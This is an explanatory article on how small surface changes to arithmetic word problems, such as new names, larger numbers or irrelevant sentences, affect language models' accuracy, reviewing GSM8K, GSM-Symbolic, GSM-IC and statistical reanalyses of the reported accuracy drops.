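# How small changes to a question affect multi-step reasoning in language models, and what accuracy loss on arithmetic word problems shows

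## Arithmetic word problems, step-by-step answers and small changes to a question

An arithmetic word problem is a short story with some quantities and a question whose answer is a number. Researchers use these problems to measure how well language models, the programs behind chatbots, handle questions that take several steps. In a common experiment, researchers take a problem that a model solves, change something that should not matter, and check whether the model still solves it. Models often fail the changed problem, and researchers disagree about what the failure means.

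Experiments of this kind predate chat models. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to the paragraphs given to sixteen question-answering systems, and the average score fell from 75% to 36%. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, built SVAMP, a set of simple variations on primary-school word problems, and the best systems of that year solved less than half of it.

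### GSM8K and the steps a model writes

Most of the later tests start from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had people write the problems individually, to avoid a set full of near-copies. Each one takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should manage all of them. Here is an invented problem in the same style:

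> Maya sells 4 baskets of apples every day for a week, at $6 a basket. She then pays $20 for her market stall. How much of the money does she have left?

Maya earns 4 × 6 = 24 dollars a day. Over seven days she earns 24 × 7 = 168 dollars. After paying 20 dollars for the stall, she has 168 − 20 = 148 dollars left.

A model that writes out those three steps before it gives 148 has produced a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) prompted models to do this by putting eight worked examples before each question. With these examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.9% of GSM8K problems, up from 17.9%. LaMDA, an older and weaker Google model, improved from 6.5% to 14.3% when it wrote the steps before the answer, but scored only 6.1% when it wrote them afterwards, so writing the steps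 first helped it reach the answer. Wei and colleagues chose the name because the text mimics a line of thought, but they left open what computation inside the model supports the answer.

Scoring on GSM8K usually checks only the final number, not the steps. A program extracts that number and compares it with the answer key, and accuracy is the share of problems on which the two match.

The answer key also has faults. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain an error that breaks them. These errors hardly mattered when models failed most of the set, but they matter more now that scores are high. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured 94% for GPT-4.1 and slightly more for Qwen-3 14B, a fairly small open model. Two per cent of the 1,319 test problems is 26 problems, and a model that scores 95% gets only 66 wrong.

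### Kinds of surface change

A surface change is an edit that leaves the required method as it was; the papers call it a perturbation. The common kinds look like this on Maya's problem:

| Change | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Maya" becomes "Priya" | 148 |
| Number format | "$6" becomes "6 dollars" | 148 |
| Irrelevant sentence (a distractor) | "Her brother keeps 9 beehives." goes in before the question | 148 |
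| Typing error | "baskets" becomes "baksets" | 148 |
| Rewording | "For one week, Maya's daily sales are 4 baskets of apples at $6 each." | 148 |
| Number | "$6" becomes "$7" | 176 |

Every row except the last leaves the answer unchanged, if the edit is made carefully. A new number needs a new entry in the answer key, and it may also make the arithmetic harder even though the method is the same. At $6.85 a basket, for example, the three steps give 27.40, 191.80 and then 171.80. Tests such as GSM-Symbolic, which fills templates with new names and numbers, can therefore change both the surface details of a question and the difficulty of its arithmetic.

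A careless edit can change the right answer to a problem. If a rewording turns "every day for a week" into "every weekday for a week", the story sounds the same, but Maya now sells for five days and the right answer is 100. A typo that changes a digit has a similar effect. Jia and Liang avoided paraphrasing because, they argued, most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

Faghih and colleagues had one model reword the questions and then judge whether each rewording still asked for exactly the same thing. A separate program tested whether each version implied the other. People who compared about 1,250 of the pairs agreed 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. The remaining 2% to 8% is large enough to matter, since the average accuracy loss on GSM8K was 3.3 to 6.4 points. However, a stricter check with several judges did not change the study's conclusions.

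### Where an answer can be lost

Suppose that a model gets Maya's problem right and then gets an edited version wrong. At least six different things could have happened.

1. The model misread the text. It took the 4 baskets as the total for the week, worked out 4 × 6 = 24, subtracted 20 and answered 4.
2. It lacked a fact. Nothing in the story gives the number of days in a week (Cobbe and colleagues name this very fact as the sort of background knowledge that GSM8K requires). A model that puts it at five arrives at 100.
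3. It used the wrong method, for instance by adding the cost of the stall, which gives 188, or by leaving out the last step and stopping at 168.
4. It slipped in a calculation. With 24 × 7 = 158 in an otherwise perfect solution, the answer comes out as 138.
5. The scoring program took the wrong thing. The model wrote "Maya has $148 left after 7 days", and a program that looks for the last number recorded 7. Or the model ran into a length limit before it reached an answer at all.
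6. The edit changed the question. The model answered 100 to the weekday version, correctly, and the old key marked it wrong.

The number 100 appears twice in that list, once from a model that is wrong about weeks and once from a model that made no mistake. All six cases score zero.

Reading a model's steps helps show why its answer was wrong, and the reasons can vary widely. Wei and colleagues went through 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers by hand. Of these, 8% had only a calculation error, 16% had correct reasoning in words but the wrong numbers in the equations, 22% were missing a single step, and 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence. LaMDA solved only one problem in seven, so these proportions can't be assumed to apply to current models.

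Even written-out steps don't always show why a model made an error. In one problem from the same paper, Tracy cuts a wire 4 feet long into pieces of 6 inches. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest PaLM first converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and answered 8. Wei and colleagues classified the error as one of semantic understanding. It could equally be classified as a missing fact, since the smaller model may have overlooked that the units differ, or it may not have retrieved that a foot has 12 inches.

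A model can also reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. One problem asks how many of 36 penguins sunbathing in the snow are left after a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. LaMDA calculated that 12 swim and 12 are in the cave, then gave the correct answer, 12, without calculating the remainder. Such coincidences were rare when the model had to produce a number. Among 50 right answers, the main text counts two such cases and the appendix counts one. If a small change to the question makes such an answer wrong, the lost accuracy does not reflect a loss of sound reasoning.

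### Accuracy drop and flips

The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the changed ones, in percentage points. A flip is a single question that the model answers correctly in one version and wrongly in the other. Flips run in both directions. If *L* questions go from right to wrong and *G* go from wrong to right, out of *N*, then

accuracy drop = 100 × (*L* − *G*) / *N*, while the share of questions that flip = 100 × (*L* + *G*) / *N*.

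Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly in their original form and 880 correctly after the questions are edited, a drop of 2 percentage points. It could have gone from right to wrong on 20 questions and from wrong to right on none, or from right to wrong on 70 and from wrong to right on 50. The model is steadier in the first case, because whether its answer was correct changed on only 20 questions, compared with 120 in the second.

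The 2-point drop is strong evidence of a real effect in the first case but not in the second. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, all 20 would go in the same direction about twice in a million tries, while a split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 would come up about once in twelve. The drop in the second case could therefore well be chance. The accuracy figures alone don't show which case applies.

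Real data look more like the second case. *perturber* (2026), which presents a software service for making such edits, previews a test in which swapping easily confused words changed around fifty of each model's answers but left accuracy almost unchanged. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 several rewordings of each GSM8K problem and took the majority answer. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, but the majority answer differed from the original answer on 12.7% of the problems.

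Some papers count only the answers that change from right to wrong. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) calls these changes flips. For three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it reports flips on 28.8% to 45.1% of 677 GSM8K problems after changes to names or number formats. These figures are large, but they don't give the accuracy drop, which also depends on how many wrong answers became right.

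### Why the original question needs asking twice

Some answers flip between right and wrong for reasons unrelated to the edit, because models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, asking it the same question twice will produce one right and one wrong answer with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. Among 300 such questions, about 96 will flip without any edit. The problem is worse if the experimenter keeps only the questions that the model answered correctly the first time. About a fifth of these will fail the second time, which looks the same as a loss caused by the edit.

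Setting the temperature to zero, the usual way to exclude chance, makes the model always take its most likely next token but does not make its answers fully repeatable. Faghih and colleagues rely on this setting to exclude chance, and Han and colleagues also use it. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, sent 3,380 requests from five benchmarks, including GSM8K, to one small model at temperature zero and then repeated the run. Restarting the software changed 1.38% of the grades, and sending the same requests in a different order changed 1.72%. These changes come from rounding. The last digits of the model's internal arithmetic depend on which other requests the machine is processing at the same time, and occasionally they change which word the model chooses. On one GSM8K problem, three runs gave the answer 26. A fourth run, using a speed-up that should not have affected the output, matched the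 others for nearly half the text, then inserted an extra word and gave the answer 13.

The repeat-question control is therefore to ask the unchanged question again, count the flips, and compare that count with the flips after the edit. At Rane's rates, repeating 1,000 unchanged questions would yield 14 to 17 flips. If an edit produced 120 flips, they would still need explaining, and so would 20 that all ran in the same direction. But Rane's rates come from one model with one software set-up, and the rate was higher on competition mathematics, where long solutions give a stray word more chances to affect the answer. One repeat is also too few, because pairs of identical restarts differed on anywhere from 25 to 62 requests. Rane recommends at least three runs. Software that fixes the order of the computer's arithmetic reduced the flips on unchanged questions to zero, but ran about 4% slower.

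Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, ran the control on much stronger models, with random sampling left on. They asked each question 20 times unedited and 20 times after a long stretch of made-up words, then measured the average size of the change per question, ignoring its direction. Chance differences don't cancel in this measure, so it is above zero even when the added text has no effect. To correct for this, they computed the same measure between two groups of answers to the unedited questions and subtracted the result. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.1 points, while the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 26.2 points after the correction. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 0.3 points, but the worst-affected tenth still lost 10. The same correction applies to word problems and small edits, although these results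 involve neither.

### The inference under test

The argument that a model was not reasoning because its accuracy fell has two premises. The first is that a model that reasons through a problem will correctly answer every version that calls for the same method. The second is that accuracy fell on the changed versions. The conclusion is that the model was doing something else, such as matching the problem to familiar text. Han and colleagues state the first premise for changes to names and number formats, which they say should not alter the answer "if a model truly understands a math problem". In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) hold much the same view of what understanding requires, but they warn that when a model fails after the numbers change, it is unclear whether the error was in the logic or the calculation.

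The second premise can fail for simple reasons. The edit may have changed the question's meaning, the scoring program may have extracted the wrong answer from the reply, or just as many answers may have changed if the original questions were run again. A good experiment can rule these out.

The first premise is harder to defend, because it does not allow for slips. A person who multiplies 24 by 7 and gets 158 instead of 168 has still reasoned about Maya's apples. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, markedly worse at solving problems. Few would conclude that those people were not reasoning. The inference holds only if the errors are of a kind or number that someone following the right method would not make.

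## Changing the names and numbers

Names and numbers are the easiest surface details to change in bulk, because a program can do it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) rewrote 100 GSM8K questions this way and tested 25 language models on them. Most of the models did worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning. Two other groups have since reanalysed the experiment and argue that chance and the larger numbers in the new questions could account for much of the loss.

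### From one question to fifty

In one GSM8K problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The task is to find how many balls were in the tube. The blocks, animals and rings add up to 48, so the answer is 14.

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned problems like this into templates by replacing the names and numbers with slots. They gave each slot a list of names or a range of numbers, and set conditions to keep the problem sensible, such as requiring that divisions leave no remainder. A program then filled the slots. In one version, Valeria's nephew has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, and the total is 238, so the same method as before gives 90 balls in the tube.

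The researchers generated 50 versions of each of the 100 templates, 5,000 questions in all, and arranged them into 50 test sets with one version of every template in each. They checked ten versions of each template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had solved. Each prompt included eight worked examples before the question. The models always generated the most likely next token, except OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which did not offer that setting.

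### Names, numbers and added clauses

When both the names and numbers were changed, 22 of the 25 models scored lower than on the original hundred questions. The table shows eight of them. All scores are percentages, and scores for the rewritten questions are averages over the 50 test sets.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
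| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 13.1 | 4.0 |

GPT-4o lost 0.1 points of accuracy, while Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 11.6. Scores also varied between test sets. Gemma2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the gap was about 15 points.

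Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the names alone and the numbers alone. They chart the 50 scores but give no table of averages. When only the names changed, a model's original score was close to the middle of its new scores. When only the numbers changed, the new scores were lower and more spread out, and changing both lowered the scores and spread them out even more. The researchers were surprised that new names caused any spread, since they would not expect it from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics.

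GSM-Symbolic also makes the problems longer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $6 + $25 = $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after the first 25 minutes, so an hour costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24. Another clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, which reduces the cost to $18.

Most models lost accuracy with the first added clause and lost more with the second. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that this fits pattern matching, because the number of steps grows steadily while the losses accelerate. But anyone would make more mistakes on a longer problem. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve 86% of three-step problems, 81% of four-step problems and 77% of five-step problems.

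A constant rate of slips per step doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Gemma2-9b-it kept 86% of its accuracy when the first clause was added, but only 61% of what remained when the second was added. A constant slip rate would make those two figures equal if each clause added the same number of steps, but the clauses may not have done so. The discount clause in the phone problem requires a comparison with $10 and then a percentage, and the researchers warn that clauses and steps don't match one to one. Also, o1-preview, a reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers), showed no decline.

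Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a goal that is new to the reasoner. From these results, they hypothesize that current models instead look for similar problems in their training data and try to copy the steps. They also based this hypothesis on another test, GSM-NoOp, in which adding an irrelevant statement to a question caused much larger losses in accuracy.

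### How much variation chance predicts

How far apart should two scores be if only chance separates them? Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, put this question to the GSM-Symbolic results. They assumed that a model has some fixed probability *p* of solving any question of this type. Its score on *N* questions then has a standard deviation of

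√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *N* ).

GPT-4o solved 95 of the 100 original questions. Ivanova and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which is more reliable near 100% than the standard formula. At the 95% level, it puts GPT-4o's underlying accuracy between roughly 89% and 98%. GPT-4o's scores on the 50 new test sets ran from about 91% to 98%, inside that interval. The instruction-tuned Llama3-8B solved 74 of the originals, which gives an interval of 65% to 82%. Its new scores ran from about 69% to 81%, also inside its interval.

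The comparison is weak because it has 5,000 new questions but only 100 originals, and adding new versions doesn't make the original score more precise. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the original score as exact. GPT-4o-mini, for example, fell from 95% to 91.7%. The average of its 50 new scores has a standard error of only 0.3 points, if the sets count as independent, so a fall of 3.3 points looks very large. But the original score has a standard error of 2.2 points, which makes the same fall unremarkable.

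Ivanova and colleagues compared each model's two scores, allowing for the uncertainty in both. Of the 25 models, 3 did significantly worse on the new questions, 1 did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. They also tested whether scores shifted in one direction across the models as a group. Scores of models from the same family tend to change together, so they used one model from each of seven families. The decline was barely significant with the largest model from each family (*p* = 0.047) and fell just short of significance with the smallest (*p* = 0.078). They call this weak evidence of a real decline.

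Mirzadeh and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper. They accept that the drops are not significant if one grants their critics' assumptions, but they reject the assumption that answers work like coin tosses. In their view, a true reasoner will get the same result on a question, right or wrong, every time the names are changed. They compare this to a pupil who takes a test with ten primary-school and ten high-school questions, gets only the primary-school ones right, and would score exactly 50% on every such test.

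If Gemma2-9B had the same 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on the 50 sets would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. If it always solved some templates and always failed the others, the standard deviation would be zero. The measured value fell between these, at 3.0 points. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the spread was smaller than their formula predicts, and they attribute this to differences in difficulty between templates.

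Occasional arithmetic errors would produce a spread of this size, so the spread doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning. The reply by Mirzadeh and colleagues is stronger when only the names change, because the arithmetic is then the same in every version. Even then, a model that makes occasional errors will make them on different versions by chance.

### Why versions of one template are not independent

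Both of these analyses leave out the fact that the 5,000 questions come from only 100 templates. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models and built the templates into their analysis. They used a mixed model, a kind of regression for results that come in groups, and fitted it separately for each language model:

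*Correct* ~ *Variant* + (1 | *Id*)

*Correct* is 1 if the language model solved the question and 0 if it didn't. *Variant* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. *Id* is the number of the template, and the term (1 | *Id*) gives every template its own level of difficulty. Written out in full, with *p* as the probability of a correct answer, the formula is

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* + *b* × *Variant* + *u*<sub>*Id*</sub>.

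The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The constant *a* sets the average difficulty, and *u*<sub>*Id*</sub> raises or lowers it for one template and all its versions. The coefficient *b* measures the effect of the new names and numbers, which Długosz and colleagues report as an odds ratio, *e*<sup>*b*</sup>. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 0.5 means a new version halves the odds of a correct answer.

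The analysis includes a template term because a model's answers to versions of the same template tend to be right or wrong together. If a model can't handle some discount rule, it will probably fail all 50 versions of the problem that contains it. Counting that one weakness as 50 independent failures would greatly understate the uncertainty in the result. On 56 of the 100 templates, Gemma-2-27b-it got either every version right or every version wrong, including the original.

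Długosz and colleagues measured the uncertainty in *b* by drawing templates at random, with repeats allowed, and fitting the formula to the sample. They did this 2,000 times for each model and looked at how much *b* varied. Each draw took a whole template, so related versions stayed together.

Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 language models, by a median of about 6 points. The drop was significant at the 5% level for 8 of them. Twenty tests at that level produce one false positive on average even when there is no real effect, so the researchers also applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. Only phi-2's drop remained significant after the correction.

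These results do not rule out a drop in the other models. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 lost 6.7 points, and its odds ratio could be anywhere from 0.34 to 1.04, which is consistent with a large effect or none. A hundred original questions are too few to detect a loss of a few points. Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, which seems unlikely to be luck alone. But all 20 answered the same hundred originals, and if those questions are a little easier than the versions made from them, every model will tend to lose accuracy.

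The rerun gave quite different scores from the first study for some models. Gemma-2-2b solved 24 of the originals, compared with 46 in 2024. Długosz and colleagues suspect changed model files or small differences in the prompt. The two largest disagreements probably have another cause. In the 2024 results table, Gemma-7b scores 50 on the original questions and its instruction-tuned version scores 33, yet both score 25.6 on the new ones. The two versions of Llama3-8B likewise share a score of 74.6. Someone may have entered the tuned model's result in both rows. In the rerun, Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points, compared with 24.4 in the 2024 table, and Llama3-8B lost 7.6 points, whereas the table shows it gaining 13.6. Two of the four significant differences that Ivanova and colleagues found depend on these rows.

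### Larger numbers

A confound is a second difference between two test sets that could by itself explain a drop in accuracy. In GSM-Symbolic, the obvious candidate is the size of the numbers. Ivanova and colleagues noticed the difference in the problem about toys, where the original total is 62 and the answer is 14. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it can't generate the original question.

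They estimated the effect of the number ranges on accuracy by giving two models plain additions. With numbers from the template's ranges, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for ranges that fit the original question. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's total loss of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. For the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B, the difference was 0.8 points. The calculation covers only one template, however.

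Długosz and colleagues looked at all of them. They gave each question a digit load, the sum of log<sub>10</sub>(*n*) over every whole number *n* that appears in figures. (Numbers in words, such as "three", don't count.) The logarithm grows by 1 for each extra digit. For the original toy problem the load is

log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 = 1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79 = 5.14,

and for Valeria's version it is

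log 71 + log 47 + log 30 + log 238 = 1.85 + 1.67 + 1.48 + 2.38 = 7.38.

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 failed Valeria's version. It added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, then subtracted 238 from 158 to get −80 and wrote that the problem must contain an error.

The new versions generally contain larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues compared the two sets of numbers with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.12, meaning that the share of numbers at or below a certain size was 12 percentage points lower in the new versions. The difference was significant at *p* < 0.001, but the test overstates the significance because it treats every number as an independent observation, even when many come from one template.

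Mirzadeh and colleagues saw a shift towards three-digit answers and judged it harmless, because Gemma2-9B and Phi3-Medium add and subtract almost perfectly up to four digits. They also checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. This 0.6-point difference per equation accumulates over multiple steps. If errors are independent and any error makes the final answer wrong, accuracy falls by a little under 2 points for three-step solutions and a little over 3 for six-step solutions.

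To separate number size from the other effects of rewriting, Długosz and colleagues added the digit load to their formula:

*Correct* ~ *Variant* + *digit load* + (1 | *Id*)

*Variant* now measures how much accuracy drops on the new version when the digit load is held fixed. This formula was fitted to the eight language models with a significant drop in accuracy. A higher load went with lower accuracy in four of them: phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini, gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Each extra unit of load multiplied phi-2's odds of solving the problem by 0.76. Valeria's version carries 2.24 more units than the original, which would multiply those odds by 0.54 and lower a 50% chance to about 35%.

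| Model | Original questions (%) | New versions (%) | Odds ratio for new version | Odds ratio with digit load held fixed | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
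| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

The drop is no longer significant for four of the eight models. With the stricter correction for multiple tests, phi-2 is again the only model with a significant drop. But a result can lose significance while the effect hardly changes. For gemma-2b the ratio moved from 0.42 to 0.49, so number size explains little of its loss, whereas for Phi-3.5-mini it moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size explains a good deal. With the original prompt, gemma-2-9b shows no sensitivity to larger numbers. It is one of the two models on which Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested arithmetic, so their finding was probably right for that model and misleading about others. Digit load is also a crude measure that leaves out decimals, fractions and the carrying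 of digits, so some of the remaining effect may come from arithmetic.

### What code and structured prompts separate

Długosz and colleagues also rewrote the eight worked examples that come before each question. One new prompt kept the ordinary prose but reworded it. Another set out every solution under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". Two others, one plain and one with the same three-part layout, asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran so that the language model didn't do the arithmetic itself. For five of the eight models, the drop in accuracy was not significant with any of the new prompts.

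The clearest case is phi-2. It solved 39.7% of the new versions with the original prompt and 46.0% with structured prose, well below its scores of 60% and 63% on the original questions. When it wrote programs, it solved 66.6% and 63.8% of the new versions, about the same as on the originals, and digit load no longer affected its accuracy. Długosz and colleagues conclude that phi-2 sets up the problems correctly but fails at the arithmetic, and these results support that conclusion. Phi-2 gave many blank replies with the original prompt only, which may account for some of its loss with that prompt but can't explain the 17-point loss with structured prose.

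The diagnosis for gemma-2b is trouble with variable binding, which means keeping track of which number belongs to which thing. Its drop was 10.1 points with the reworded prose and disappeared with the structured layout, which lists every quantity next to its label. This evidence is weaker because the gap closed mainly through a fall in gemma-2b's score on the original questions, from 21% to 12%, a difference of nine questions. Its score on the new versions rose from 10.9% to 14.5%.

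The accuracy of gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, a Mistral model trained for mathematics, dropped significantly only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not affect their accuracy with that prompt. Długosz and colleagues suggested patterns learnt in training, as Mirzadeh and colleagues had for language models in general, but only because they could find no other explanation. With the reworded prose, gemma-2-9b still lost 5.5 points, but the test was too weak to distinguish that loss from chance.

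The results for Llama-3-8B are better evidence about the effect of layout than about the effect of names and numbers. Its accuracy on the original questions fell from 55% with the usual prompt to 21% with the reworded prose and 16% with the structured prose, and the model often gave no answer. Długosz and colleagues suggest that it could not follow an unfamiliar layout and solve a problem at the same time, which they call dual-task interference, a term from psychology.

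They present all these diagnoses as hypotheses, which only examining the models' internals could confirm. A model may simply have seen more text in one format than in another. The study also covers only open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, none of them recent.

### Memorised test questions

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model may have been trained on its questions and answers. If so, the model recalls some answers instead of working them out. This inflates its score on the original questions, and the score drops when the numbers change because the remembered answers are no longer correct. Mirzadeh and colleagues raised this possibility themselves.

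A direct way to test for memorisation is to write new problems and keep them private. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, which imitates the style and difficulty of GSM8K. According to Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, researchers who ran such retests attributed part of the drop in accuracy to memorisation. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) also interprets the lower scores on GSM-Symbolic as a sign that some of the performance on GSM8K comes from memory.

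Memorisation fits the finding that new names do little harm. If Sophie becomes Valeria but the numbers stay the same, her tube still holds 14 balls, so a remembered answer is still correct. But a model that reasons well and sometimes miscalculates would show the same pattern. Memory of the original questions also can't explain why scores varied among the 50 new sets, since none of those questions had been published when Mirzadeh and colleagues ran the test. Nor can it explain why phi-2 recovered when it wrote programs.

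The two explanations lead to different conclusions about reasoning. Suppose Gemma2-9b-it remembered the answers to eight of the original questions and worked out the other 79 it got right. The drop would then show that GSM8K had overstated the model's ability by eight points. It would not be evidence that the model failed to reason on the 79% of new questions it solved without having seen them. To conclude that, one has to argue that it solved them by copying steps from similar problems, and a drop in accuracy can't show whether it did.

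### Newer models

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) repeated the comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive Anthropic model. Kutakh drew 1,000 of the 5,000 new versions at random and tested each one alongside its original. When Haiku wrote its steps in prose, it solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the new versions, a drop of 1.3 points. It solved only the original in 18 pairs (1.8%) and only the new version in 5.

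If each of those 23 flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in a hundred tries. The true probability is higher, because the 1,000 pairs come from only 100 original problems and one awkward template can produce several flips. For example, when Haiku wrote a program instead of prose, it failed 9 of the 11 new versions of one problem, and only 31 pairs in the whole test went from right to wrong with that method. The total of 23 flips is also not far above the 14 to 17 expected from Rane's rates for repeated questions, although those rates come from another model.

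Writing programs did not help Haiku as it had helped phi-2. The drop was 1.7 points when Haiku wrote one program per problem, and 1.4 when it wrote and ran the code step by step. Kutakh argues that Haiku already handles the arithmetic in these problems well in prose, so there is little for a program to correct, and a program that sets the problem up wrongly will still run. The differences between the three methods were not significant (*p* = 0.096).

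Haiku also failed every version of a problem about Pat's flower bed, whatever the method, but the key's answer looks like one of the faulty ones. The bed is 111 feet long, the flowers grow 12 inches wide, and Pat leaves 1.5 feet between plants. She owns 17 flowers and buys the rest at $6 each. The key gives $342, and Haiku kept answering about $162. Kutakh treats this mainly as a failure of understanding, but he also suggests trying such problems on people, in case the wording is at fault.

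The answer key is probably wrong. Forty-five flowers, each 1 foot wide, with 44 gaps of 1.5 feet between them, fill exactly 45 + 66 = 111 feet. Pat already has 17, so she needs 28 more, which cost $168. Haiku's answer of $162 is one flower short. The key's $342 would pay for 57 flowers, which is the number you get by dividing 111 by 1.5, ignoring the width of the plants, and subtracting Pat's 17 from the resulting 74. A problem like this lowers the scores on both the original and the changed questions, so the drop between them stays the same.

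Golsefid used the same 100 questions but kept the numbers fixed, so number size could not explain a change in accuracy. She tested four models on versions with rephrased wording, typing errors or a different layout. The stronger models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, handled these changes well. But under her main measure, a model fails only when it loses a fifth of its original accuracy, so a drop like Haiku's would not count.

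Haiku may have learnt from the new versions as well as the original questions, because the GSM-Symbolic questions were public before February 2025, which Kutakh gives as the end date of the model's training data. Memorisation could therefore make Haiku's drop in accuracy too small, whereas in 2024 it could make the drop too large.

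## Adding an irrelevant sentence

Adding an irrelevant sentence doesn't change the original problem. The numbers get no larger and an answer memorized from training data is still correct, so two of the explanations for the losses on GSM-Symbolic don't apply. A wrong answer suggests that the model misjudged which quantities the question needs. However, the added sentence may also have been more relevant than the experimenter thought, which explains most of the best-known result, according to a 2026 replication.

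### Bus rides and shoe sizes

Shi and colleagues ran an early test in 2023 and called it GSM-IC, for "irrelevant context". They added one sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems, just before the question. In one problem, Jeanne wants to ride the Ferris wheel (5 tickets), the roller coaster (4) and the bumper cars (4). She already has 5 tickets, so she needs 5 + 4 + 4 − 5 = 8 more. The added sentence might be that Jeanne's sister rides 7 kilometres to the bus station every day, or that Jack's shoe size is 1,000.

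Shi and colleagues generated the sentences from templates and varied three features. The topic was either related to the story, like the bus ride, or unrelated, like the shoe size. The person was either connected to one of the characters or a stranger. The number was either within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range. The combinations produced 58,052 questions, and the researchers tested two models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on 4,000 of them.

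They also checked by hand that every sentence was acceptable English and did not change the standard solution. One sentence that passed, about the age of Claire's father, is still odd because it implies that he was 14 when she was born.

The table gives the results for one of the two models, code-davinci-002, as percentages. A "least-to-most" prompt has the model first split the problem into smaller questions. The instruction was "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The majority vote used the most common of the model's 20 answers to each question.

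| Prompt | Original | Sentence added | Sentence added, with instruction | Original, majority vote | Sentence added, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 96.0 | 88.1 |
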